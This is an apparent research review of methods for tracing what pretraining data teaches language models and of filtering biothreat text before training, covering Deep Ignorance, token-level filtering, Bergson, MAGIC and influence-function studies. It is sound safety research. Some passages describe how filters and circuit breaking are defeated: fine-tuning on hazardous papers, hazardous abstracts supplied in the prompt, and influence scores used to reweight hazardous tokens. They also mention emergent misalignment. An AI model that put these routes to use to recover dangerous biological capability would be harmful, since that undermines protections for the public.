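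TrackStar's examples show how a passage can influence an answer without stating it. For the fact that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage explained that Gerlaw City "is named after Robert Gerlaw". This reinforces the pattern that places are often named after people, though it has nothing to do with Disney. For the claim that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a California professor, also called Alemayehu, who writes on Ethiopia. The model may have predicted the city from the name alone, without having learned anything about Shumye.

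Other results were irrelevant. For example, the top passage for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit advertised a podcast about comics and films. Very common facts were also harder to trace, perhaps because the model learns them early and its gradients for them are close to zero by the end of training. Auditors who use only the final checkpoint could therefore have the most trouble tracing the hazardous knowledge that a model has learned best. Earlier checkpoints, which fully open releases provide, might help.

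As the models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often. Chang and colleagues suggest that better models depend more on text that actually contains the fact. Even at 8 billion parameters, though, the passages that stated the fact and those that most influenced the answer were not always the same. Grosse and colleagues found that larger models drew on more loosely related text, and the kind of query may explain the difference. A web page can state which country a college is in, but a model's reply about being shut down has no such source, so the closest match may be a story with a similar theme.

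### Procedures and grammar

A dangerous skill usually involves more than recalling facts. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual recall with mathematical reasoning in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their estimated influence on the answers.

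For the 7-billion-parameter model, the answer to a factual question appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time. For mathematics the figure was 7.4 percent. The larger model's figures were 30 percent and zero, though Ruis and colleagues attributed the lower factual score to its more obscure questions. Many of the missing mathematical steps did occur elsewhere in the 5 million documents but ranked low.

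The documents that ranked high for mathematics often explained a method. The top 100 documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Documents that were influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for the others. Ruis and colleagues checked whether similar wording explained this by writing control questions that looked alike but needed no calculation, and the pattern mostly disappeared.

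Ruis and colleagues ranked only a sample of the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens, and acknowledge that documents containing the answers might matter more in the part they did not search. Their removal tests used fine-tuning, a smaller training stage than pretraining. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, deleted the 2,000 that EK-FAC ranked highest, and fine-tuned it again. Accuracy was 38 percent, compared with 57 percent after deleting 2,000 at random. This is good evidence that the rankings identify examples that matter in fine-tuning, but they lacked the resources to repeat the test on pretraining data.

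In October 2026, Dai, Zhou and colleagues did retrain models from scratch, on a much smaller scale. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, they studied how language models learn points of grammar that their training text rarely illustrates. They trained models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability.

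For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, Dai and colleagues ranked every training sentence by influence. They then deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that were not direct evidence, meaning sentences that did not contain the construction itself. These made up about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They retrained the model with the same starting parameters and data order.

Deleting the indirect evidence for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena and all five starting models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test did less damage. Deleting a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, but deleting the evidence for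 a different phenomenon lowered it by only 0.3, so the deleted sentences weren't simply good training text in general.

Direct evidence made up a median of 5.7 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and at most 34.1 percent. It was more common near the top of the rankings. For sentences built on "there is" or "there are", it accounted for 90 percent of the top 100 but 15 percent of the top 60,000. An auditor who read the first page of results would conclude that the model had learned the construction from examples of it, and miss most of the other sentences that the deletion test showed to be important.

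Some of the evidence classed as indirect was actually direct. For example, one of the 15 phenomena is agreement between words like "those" and the noun that follows. The filter for direct evidence recognised only nouns on a fixed list, which did not include "products", so it missed the phrase "those products". The largest losses also tended to be in constructions that the models had barely learned in the first place. Even so, the comparison with random deletion shows that an influence ranking can find a group of sentences that a model needs, including many that a search for the construction would not return.

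Estimating influence took 190 hours of processor time on Nvidia L40S chips, while training the 275 models to check the estimates took about 5,700 hours on faster H100 chips.

### Dangerous skills and harmless-looking text

None of these studies traced a dangerous skill, and findings about grammar in a tiny model may not apply to virology in a large one. But they give auditors reason to doubt that a dangerous skill must come from text that looks dangerous.

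The doubt is weakest for isolated facts. For a WMDP question about which gene has a certain function, the C4 results suggest that the influential documents will often include papers that state the answer, along with others that only make it a likely guess. Helping somebody work out why a laboratory procedure failed is more like the slope questions. The model might have learned to do that from brewing guides, undergraduate practicals and forum posts about harmless bacteria, none of which mention a pathogen.

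If a developer removed every document that an auditor found by searching for a list of alarming terms, the model might lose some specific facts but keep most of its ability to troubleshoot. A corpus with no alarming documents could still produce a model with worrying skills. Keyword search is also a poor way to choose candidates for an influence estimate, for the reason Grosse and colleagues gave when they stopped filtering by keyword.

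It would be safer to start from the model's answers and rank the documents without filtering them first. The auditor could also trace harmless questions with the same format and similar vocabulary, as Ruis and colleagues did with their controls, and set aside documents that rank high for both sets. The remaining documents need careful reading, because an obvious common theme may be misleading. In their paper on steering pretraining, Matlin and colleagues point out that shared wording, source type and text structure can all produce the same score. A top-ranked document may also be noise, like the podcast in the Cadillac example, so it would be reckless to name one web page as the origin of a dangerous ability based on its rank alone.

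A group of documents is easier to test than a single page, and the grammar study is an example of a convincing test. If the group consists of ordinary laboratory manuals, however, the auditor may have found the real source of the skill but nothing the developer could sensibly delete, because the model probably also learned from those manuals how to help students and working biologists.

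## Deep Ignorance and the removal of biothreat text before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested the removal of knowledge related to biological weapons by deleting about 35 million documents from a pretraining corpus of 410 million. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest and compared them with a model trained on the full corpus. Nobody seems to have published a stronger removal test of hazardous knowledge at the pretraining stage.

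The team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted to make open-weight models safer rather than trace sources, so they picked the documents by topic and did not estimate each one's influence on the model.

### The filter

The filter begins with a list of terms. Along with WMDP, Li and colleagues had published 24,453 biology papers that contain the proxy knowledge, including sources for the test questions. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to extract specialised terms from 15,231 of these papers, then dropped those that were too common in ordinary biology, which left 6,178. The list is still broad, and a random sample of it includes "bioinformatics", "viral evolution" and "inactivated vaccine".

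Documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents, stay in the corpus without further review. This stage takes very little compute because looking up words doesn't require GPUs.

The other 8.42 percent can go to a second stage, a small text classifier called ModernBERT-Large. The team fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of which contained proxy knowledge. They also had a language model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles, because the web presents the same information in many forms. The classifier reads a document in chunks and rejects it if any chunk has an estimated probability above 0.0105 of containing proxy knowledge. The team set this very low threshold because they preferred to remove too much.

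Applying both stages to all the training data took an estimated 0.83 percent of the compute needed to train one model. About half of that went to generating synthetic examples for the classifier.

For the two filtered models used in most of the tests, the team deleted every pretraining document with two or more listed terms and did not use the classifier. The models differ in mid-training, the last 50 billion tokens. The Strong Filter uses the word list alone there too and removes 9.36 percent of the documents, while the Weak Filter adds the classifier and removes 4.96 percent.

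### How much harmless text the filter removed

The word list caught 98 percent of the labelled test documents that contained proxy knowledge. However, only 58 percent of the scientific papers it flagged contained such knowledge, and the figure fell to 44 percent when the test included web pages. O'Brien and colleagues do not report these figures for the classifier. They did not measure either filter's errors on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

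Probably far less than 44 percent of the flagged documents were on topic. To train its classifier, Deep Ignorance used Llama 3.3 70B to label about 75,000 web documents that the word list had flagged. The paper's breakdown of the training set implies that Llama labeled 8,538 of these, or 11 percent, as containing proxy knowledge, even though it was told to count borderline cases. If the same share held for the whole pretraining corpus, about 4 million of the deleted documents were on topic and 30 million were not.

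This estimate is rough because it depends on one model's labels. A less sensitive setting of the classifier gives a similar estimate, though the classifier was trained partly on the same labels. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier removed 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the word list removed.

The preprint of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) includes a few randomly chosen documents that the Weak Filter removed from mid-training. Some are medical papers, for example on hepatitis B. Others include a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about hiding source code. The researchers concede that the filters probably have high false-positive rates and name discussion of Covid as a common cause.

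### Scores with and without the deleted text

All the models have the same architecture and training settings and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some text more than once to reach that total. One run took about 15,600 H100-hours, which would cost about $31,000 at $2 an hour, the price implied by the Olmo 3 team's cost estimate. The compute contract for all the project's pretraining runs was $476,000.

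A model can score 46 percent on the biology section of WMDP by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions. One leaves out 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone. The other shows the model only the question and checks which answer it assigns the highest probability.

| | Unfiltered | Strong Filter | Weak Filter |
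|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents removed | none | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Mid-training documents removed | none | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, guessable questions left out | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

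EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, describes the filtered models' scores as close to random chance. This is true when the answer options are hidden, but on the version of the test without guessable questions, where chance is 25 percent, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. They may have inferred some answers from general biology or learned them from documents the filter missed.

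The filtered models could also have done badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions in training. To check this, the team fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the Weak Filter model on almost 99,000 general multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on WMDP and the gap between them stayed the same, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

The study has no control model with an equal number of random documents deleted. This is not a serious gap, because a shortage of text would also have lowered the general scores, which hardly changed. The team also used the classifier in pretraining for two more models. All four filtered models lost six to nine points on the version of the test without guessable questions.

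A more useful experiment would be to delete the same number of ordinary biology and medical papers. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether the model needed text about biological threats in particular or just a lot of virology and immunology.

### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

A model may also score badly because later training has suppressed knowledge it still has. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a chosen subject comes up. When they fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken models soon recovered biothreat knowledge that the text did not teach. The filtered models' scores did not change, which is good evidence that they had never learned the material.

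The team also fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens over two passes through the collection. This took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Every model's score rose, but the filtered models stayed below the unfiltered model's original score. Circuit breaking failed after a small fraction of this training. The team estimates that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences.

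EleutherAI calls this resistance rather than robustness because enough good data would presumably teach the model anything. An attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can easily run several thousand more, but the papers to train on are harder to obtain. Creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000, and assembling a collection of really dangerous documents might take much more expertise.

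### A class of documents and its members

The experiment shows that much of the tested knowledge depended on a class of documents the researchers found by topic. In Matlin and colleagues' proposed scheme, this is a well-supported intervention claim.

Deep Ignorance does not show which of the deleted documents mattered. The word list would flag an article about a cancelled tournament as readily as a virology paper, and the models' scores can't be used to separate their effects. An auditor might try to narrow the search by restoring half of the deleted documents and training again, at about $31,000 a run. But many papers teach the same facts, so restoring either half might bring back most of the score without helping the auditor find an individual source.

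The released models allow an easier check for needless removal, because one of them was trained with a filter that deleted only 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents. If that model scores as low as the others on WMDP, most of the 35 million deletions were unnecessary.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the Weak Filter model on some of the deleted text, using the 80,000 mid-training documents that the classifier rated most likely to contain proxy knowledge. The model scored noticeably lower on WMDP than it did after fine-tuning on an equal amount of text from the WMDP papers. The questions came from papers in that collection, so the comparison favored the papers. Still, the result suggests that the knowledge was spread thinly through the deleted text, and that a high classifier score is a poor guide to how much a model learns from a document. The researchers expect an attacker with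 all the deleted documents would do better.

Another experiment shows that a WMDP score can be a poor measure of a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with false information, hoping that a model trained on them would learn wrong answers. Training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The team suspects that the biological vocabulary helped the models guess. An influence method could therefore rank a document as a strong influence on a WMDP score even if every technical statement in it were wrong.

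The researchers built their word list from the collection of papers the test was based on, an advantage most auditors would lack. An auditor investigating another hazard would first have to assemble a comparable collection. The team published the training mix and the filtering code but withheld the deleted documents as a precaution, so anyone who wants to study those documents would have to reconstruct the set.

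### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering did not stop the models from using biothreat information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the WMDP papers. The filtered models scored close to chance when they answered from memory, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract.

So the deleted documents supplied the facts, while the ability to read a biology abstract and apply it came from the rest of the corpus. An auditor could not reasonably attribute that ability to any particular group of documents, because almost all scientific text probably contributes to it.

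This matters more now that many models can search the web. A model may get the dangerous fact from a document it finds while answering, and that document would not be in the training data. An auditor who finds no hazardous text in the corpus therefore learns little about what such a model can do with a search engine.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstracts. EleutherAI sees a benefit in filtering for companies that keep their weights private, since they could still let trusted users connect the model to a database of the removed material.

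### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month as the *Deep Ignorance* preprint. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a model from scratch on the rest. Its accuracy on WMDP was 30.8 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for a model trained on unfiltered data. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

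The 2.9-point fall is a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over guessing. By the same measure, the Weak and Strong Filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42 and 46 percent of the lead on the full set of biology questions. The comparison is loose because the subjects and models differ. Chen and colleagues call their model medium-sized but don't give its exact size or the share of data they removed, so an outsider can't tell how large a class of documents the 2.9 points depended on.

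The comparison of classifiers in *Deep Ignorance* is more useful to an auditor. It covers six ways of recognising harmful text, tested on synthetic documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and 1 is perfect.) A much smaller fine-tuned model came second with 0.94.

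Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team scanned everything with the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second check. Filtering with both models slightly raised the WMDP score, while filtering with the small model alone lowered it. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A classifier that is very good at recognising hazardous text may still be bad at finding the text that a model learns from, and the team discovered this only by training models on the filtered data.

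Other companies have revealed less. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data of an open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". When *Deep Ignorance* came out, EleutherAI complained that no developer reporting such a filter had described how it worked, how much it removed or what effect it had. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune that the companies were "incredibly secretive".

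### Filtering individual tokens

An otherwise harmless page can contain one hazardous sentence, and a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or remove the page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages, as an example of a model learning from such fragments.

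Because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They trained a classifier to label each token by its context, so that "virus" counts as medical in an article about infection but not in one about computer security. In one version of the method, the model still reads the flagged tokens but is not trained to predict them. The other version, which worked better, replaces them with a blank marker.

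They measured the effect by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text just as badly. For the largest model trained with blanked-out tokens, this was about 1/7,000 of the compute used to train it. For a model of the same size trained with whole documents removed, it was about 1/30.

The apparently large gap between token filtering and document filtering narrows on medical exams. Both left the models near chance on two sets of exam questions, though the token-filtered models did somewhat worse on one. The difference was clearer when the models wrote their own answers to health questions. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the token-filtered models' answers at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering reduced correctness less. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly but did not lower scores in other subjects.

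Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical papers. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as a model that had gone through unlearning. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. *Deep Ignorance* found that document filtering had a far larger advantage over post-training methods. The studies used different unlearning methods, subjects and measures of recovery, so it is hard to say which of these explains the difference.

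For an auditor, token filtering narrows the class of text from whole documents to passages within them, but still defines that class by subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects tokens about medicine, which only approximate the tokens that improve a model's medical ability, and that it may miss some influential text. Both they and Chen and colleagues suggest choosing what to remove by its estimated influence. Later work with the Bergson library moves toward this by tracing a *Deep Ignorance* model's biosecurity score to individual tokens.

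### Larger models, and skills

No public study seems to have repeated the biothreat experiment on a much larger model. The best evidence about size comes from Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. Their largest model is small, though, and they warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses.

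Some other results in Deep Ignorance make this a reasonable worry. Even a small increase in the errors added to the classifier's labels made filtering much less effective. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to recover the missing knowledge.

The *Deep Ignorance* models were also weak for their size. The unfiltered model scored 53 percent on the full WMDP biology test, while the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 67 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the model passed 50 percent, to save money for the filtering experiments. Olmo 3's pretraining data is about 12 times as large as theirs. A filter that misses 2 percent of the relevant documents would leave about 12 times as many in a corpus of that size, and it is an open question whether a stronger model could learn the subject from them.

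There is even less evidence on skills. WMDP and the medical exams mostly test facts, and Rathi and Radford say that the field needs better tests of what models can do with them. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no formal instruction tuning and answered only single questions, so they were never tested on planning an experiment or working out why one had failed. A newer model that reasons at length might reconstruct some of the missing facts from general biology, which such filters deliberately leave in. Models may also keep practical skills after one topic is removed, if they learn those skills from as wide a range of documents as the influence studies suggest.

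Filtering seems to work worst on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with a prompt full of bad examples. They suspect that precise facts come from a small subset of documents, whereas a tendency to comply requires no precise knowledge. Some of Olmo 3's behaviours also persisted after the removal of training examples that researchers suspected of causing them.

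## Bergson and the tracing of a biosecurity score to individual tokens

The Deep Ignorance team chose which documents to delete by subject, so their experiment could not show which passages a model learns from. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, June 2026) examines that question using one of the filtered models. The paper introduces an open-source library for data attribution, and the biosecurity study is one of its demonstrations.

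They started from the Strong Filter model and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens. About 85 percent of these came from the WMDP forget set, a set of papers that the benchmark's developers released for unlearning research. The rest came from Deep Ignorance's mid-training data. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small number of added ones. The run took only about 1,000 steps at their batch size.

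They then used a method called MAGIC to estimate how much each training token had helped or hurt the model on WMDP's biology questions, excluding questions a model can guess from the answer options. To check the estimates, they retrained the model twice, once without the 10 percent of tokens that scored highest and once without a random 10 percent. Bergson removes a token by ignoring the model's error on it, so the model still reads it as context. The loss on the questions rose by 0.062 without the high-scoring tokens and by 0.003 without the random ones.

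The roughly twentyfold difference is good evidence that the scores picked out tokens the model was learning from, but the effect is small. If the loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct answer, as is usual, a rise of 0.062 lowers a typical probability by about 6 percent, for example from 40 percent to 37.6. That would change the model's answer to few questions, and Quirke and colleagues don't report how many it answered correctly.

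Random deletion is also a weak control, because it removes many commas and common words from which the model probably learns little biology. Deleting the same number of technical terms would have shown whether MAGIC does better than a specialist dictionary.

The main limitation for an auditor is that the study traced a short fine-tuning run on concentrated data. The researchers knew where the new knowledge would come from because they had supplied it, mostly as papers the test was based on. In pretraining, the relevant text is scattered through hundreds of billions of tokens, and a model may learn the same facts from textbooks and encyclopedias instead. The study therefore shows that an auditor can narrow a known source down to particular tokens, but not that anyone could find an unknown source in a pretraining corpus.

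A developer who filters single tokens, as Rathi and Radford did, could still narrow down a known source by choosing tokens by influence instead of by subject. Someone could also use the scores to emphasize hazardous tokens instead of removing them. Reweighting these tokens improves accuracy on the benchmark, according to the ethics statement in the Bergson paper. The team did not release the final artifacts.

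### Following a training run backwards

The influence functions described earlier use only the finished model. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead differentiates through the training run. It gives each training example a weight, equal to 1 in the real run, and calculates how a small change in that weight would affect the final score.

The calculation starts at the end of training and goes back one step at a time:

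1. Calculate how the score depends on the final state, meaning the parameters and the optimizer's running averages.
2. Load the batch of data from the last step and calculate how the weight of each example in it affected the score through that step.
3. Calculate how the score depends on the state before that step, then repeat the process for the step before.
4. Add up each example's effects over all the steps in which it appeared.

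A hypothetical model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and its score is the final value of θ. It trains on three examples in turn, and each moves θ halfway towards that example's target. With targets of 8, 2 and 5, θ goes from 0 to 4, then to 3, then back to 4.

The third example moved θ by 1, and no later step changed that, so its effect on the score is 1. The second moved θ by −1, but the third step halved the effect of everything before it, leaving −0.5. The first moved θ by 4, and the second and third steps each halved that, leaving 1.

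| Example | Target | Immediate change in θ | Effect on the score, by MAGIC | Effect estimated from the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | +4 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Second | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| Third | 5 | +1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Removing any one of the examples and retraining changes the score by exactly the amount MAGIC gives, with the sign reversed. The last column applies the ordinary influence formula at θ = 4. The first and third examples matter equally, but this formula makes the first look four times as important because it does not account for the order in which the model saw them.

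MAGIC can still mispredict the effect of removing several examples together. If both the first and third examples are missing, θ ends at 1, a drop of 3, but adding up their separate effects predicts a drop of 2. Ilyas and Engstrom found the same weakness in real models, where their predictions were almost perfect when they removed a random 1 percent of the data but noticeably worse at 20 percent. The biosecurity check removed 10 percent, all of it from the top of the ranking, so MAGIC may have estimated the size of the total effect poorly even though it ranked the tokens well.

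The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slightly larger change in an example's weight has a slightly larger effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and adapting one can take work. A simple workaround is to start tracing only after a few hundred training steps, but this leaves out the earliest data. An auditor who wanted to use MAGIC on an existing model's pretraining would probably have to repeat that training with a modified recipe, and would then be tracing a slightly different model.

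Attribution may also be less accurate for long runs. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines related methods that follow the course of training, and finds that the learning rate and the length of the run govern one of their main sources of error. The analysis does not cover MAGIC, but the biosecurity run was short and used a low learning rate, so it would be rash to expect the same accuracy in pretraining.

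### Methods that use fewer checkpoints

MAGIC needs the model's state at every training step. Saving every state would take an enormous amount of disk space, so MAGIC saves some and recomputes the others. SOURCE, a method from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin et al., 2024), avoids most of this work by dividing training into a few segments and treating the gradients and the curvature of the loss as constant within each one. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in their experiments.

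SOURCE suits models trained in stages. An influence function computed on the finished model assumes that the final parameters are the best fit to all the training data at once. A model trained on web pages and then on chat examples may have partly forgotten the web pages, so the assumption fails for the earlier data. SOURCE can treat each stage as a separate segment, which makes it a natural choice for Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. But Bae and colleagues tested the method by retraining their models hundreds of times, which is practical only for models much smaller than Olmo 3.

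The influence methods EK-FAC and TrackStar need only one checkpoint, so either will work on an open-weight model if the auditor has candidate documents. Without intermediate checkpoints, the auditor can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on fine-tuning that the auditor carries out.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers often compare these methods by their linear datamodeling score. The test has four parts:

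1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its loss on the query.
3. Predict the same losses by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and measured losses, and average it over many queries.

A correlation of 1 means that the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means that its order was unrelated to the real one. Suppose a method predicts that four models will rank A, B, C, D from lowest loss to highest, and the real order is B, A, C, D. The prediction swaps one neighbouring pair, so the correlation is 0.8.

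Quirke and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They used 50 queries and trained 400 models on different subsets.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Checkpoints needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | Every step, saved or recomputed | Three to five times the cost of training, for each query |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | A few | Gradients and curvature at each checkpoint |
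| EK-FAC | 0.26 | One | Gradients for all the data, plus curvature |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | One | Gradients for all the data, which later queries can reuse |

MAGIC accounts for roughly 96 percent of the variation in the measured losses, compared with roughly 19 percent for SOURCE, 9 percent for EK-FAC and 4 percent for TrackStar. These figures are the squares of the ordinary correlations, which the paper also gives.

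Part of the gap comes from what each method predicts. Training the same model twice usually gives two different results, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. MAGIC fixes both and predicts what would have happened in one particular run. Most other methods estimate the average over many runs, so they cannot account for differences between individual runs. An auditor investigating one released model would want a prediction for that model's own run, but would need its exact starting parameters and data order to get one from MAGIC.

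The test is also unkind to TrackStar, because there is little reason for the sum of its normalized scores to predict a loss.

A method with a low score can still be useful, because the top of its ranking can be reliable even when most of the ranking is noise. In the fine-tuning test by Ruis and colleagues, deleting EK-FAC's top-ranked examples did far more damage than deleting random ones. An auditor could reasonably use such a method to find a group of documents worth testing, but would have much more trouble defending a claim that the 40th document mattered more than the 400th.

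### The price of accuracy

For a single query, MAGIC can take less compute than EK-FAC. In a small image-recognition test by Ilyas and Engstrom, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one GPU, and EK-FAC was at least 20 times slower. But MAGIC needs another pass back through training for every new query, whereas the compute EK-FAC needs hardly grows. Quirke and colleagues limited the compute by averaging all the WMDP questions into one query. The result describes the whole score, so an auditor can't use it to identify which tokens taught the model any particular fact.

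Pretraining is far more expensive to trace. One query costs three to five times as much as training, which would be about $90,000 to $155,000 for a Deep Ignorance model and about $8 million to $14 million for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Nobody seems to have published a MAGIC run on pretraining for a model of either size.

The single-checkpoint methods are easier to run on large models. With Bergson, Quirke and colleagues completed EK-FAC on a 14-billion-parameter model using one machine with eight GPUs. A plain comparison of gradients, which ignores curvature, worked on a 72-billion-parameter model. They advise people to choose the method closest to MAGIC that their resources allow, and single out biosecurity filtering as a task where very high accuracy is crucial. For pretraining data, an auditor is less likely to have the resources for that level of accuracy than for any lower one.

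### Toxic language

Token scores had already proved useful in research on toxic language. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used them because deleting the whole documents that EK-FAC ranked highest had little effect, as described earlier.

To stop words like "the" from ranking highly, they also subtracted each token's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text. They favoured documents in which many tokens scored highly, since an isolated high score was often noise. They included the token on either side of each one they picked, and in the end selected 2 percent of a billion-token training set.

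The team then compared ways of using the selection. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and counted the prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation.

| Training method | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58% |
| Documents flagged by a toxicity classifier replaced with clean text | 33% |
| Selected tokens ignored | 26% |
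| Selected tokens penalised | 9% |

The result for ignored tokens is the most informative for an auditor, because ignoring a token is close to removing it. Toxicity fell by more than half, with almost no change in how well the model predicted ordinary text. The selected tokens had clearly contributed to the toxicity, and the selection worked better than a classifier designed to recognise toxic language. Penalising the tokens reduced toxicity further, to 9 percent, which is useful to a developer. But penalising also trains the model not to produce those tokens, so the further drop gives no further evidence of where the toxicity came from.

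Coalson and colleagues also reduced the computing time needed for scoring. Scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter model would have taken 145 hours on an H100 chip. With a 160-million-parameter model and some shortcuts, it took 7.5 hours, and the tokens the smaller model selected worked nearly as well for the larger models. At that rate, scoring all of Dolma 3 Mix would take about 44,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $90,000 at $2 an hour.

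This saving probably would not carry over to hazardous knowledge. Even a tiny model can produce insults, but it can't answer questions about virology, so an auditor of biological knowledge would need a larger model to do the scoring.

Some harmful behaviours have no standard test or correct answer from which to calculate a loss. For these, Bergson can start from a set of the model's own responses, which another model grades by how strongly they show the behaviour. Quirke and colleagues cite work by Jaburi and others (2025) that used this technique to study emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples from a narrow area makes a model behave badly in general. Removing the data the technique identified reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text, and sometimes more.

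### When influence estimates fail

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports much worse results. The researchers mixed 20 harmful examples into sets of harmless ones and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on the mixed sets. They then checked whether each method ranked a harmful training example first when given a harmful response from the models.

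The influence methods were right 82 to 95 percent of the time when half the examples were harmful. When only 8 percent were harmful, their accuracy fell to between 0.1 and 7.3 percent for Llama 2, worse than picking at random, and to between 10 and 21 percent for Mistral. For a response about insider trading, one method's top example was about recycling paper. A far simpler technique, which compares the model's internal activity on two texts, was right at least 96 percent of the time in the same test.

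This is a serious warning, since harmful text makes up much less than 8 percent of most training data. But Li, Zhao and colleagues tested three rough influence methods, none of them EK-FAC, SOURCE or MAGIC. One of their explanations is that the usual numerical safeguards remove most of the curvature information, which would account for methods with and without a Hessian doing about equally well. Better approximations might avoid this problem.

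They also argue that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not reflect changes in behaviour. As evidence, they show that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, although only the harmful data made it comply with dangerous requests. This argument is weaker, because an influence function also depends on the direction in which the parameters move, and two moves of the same length can have very different effects.

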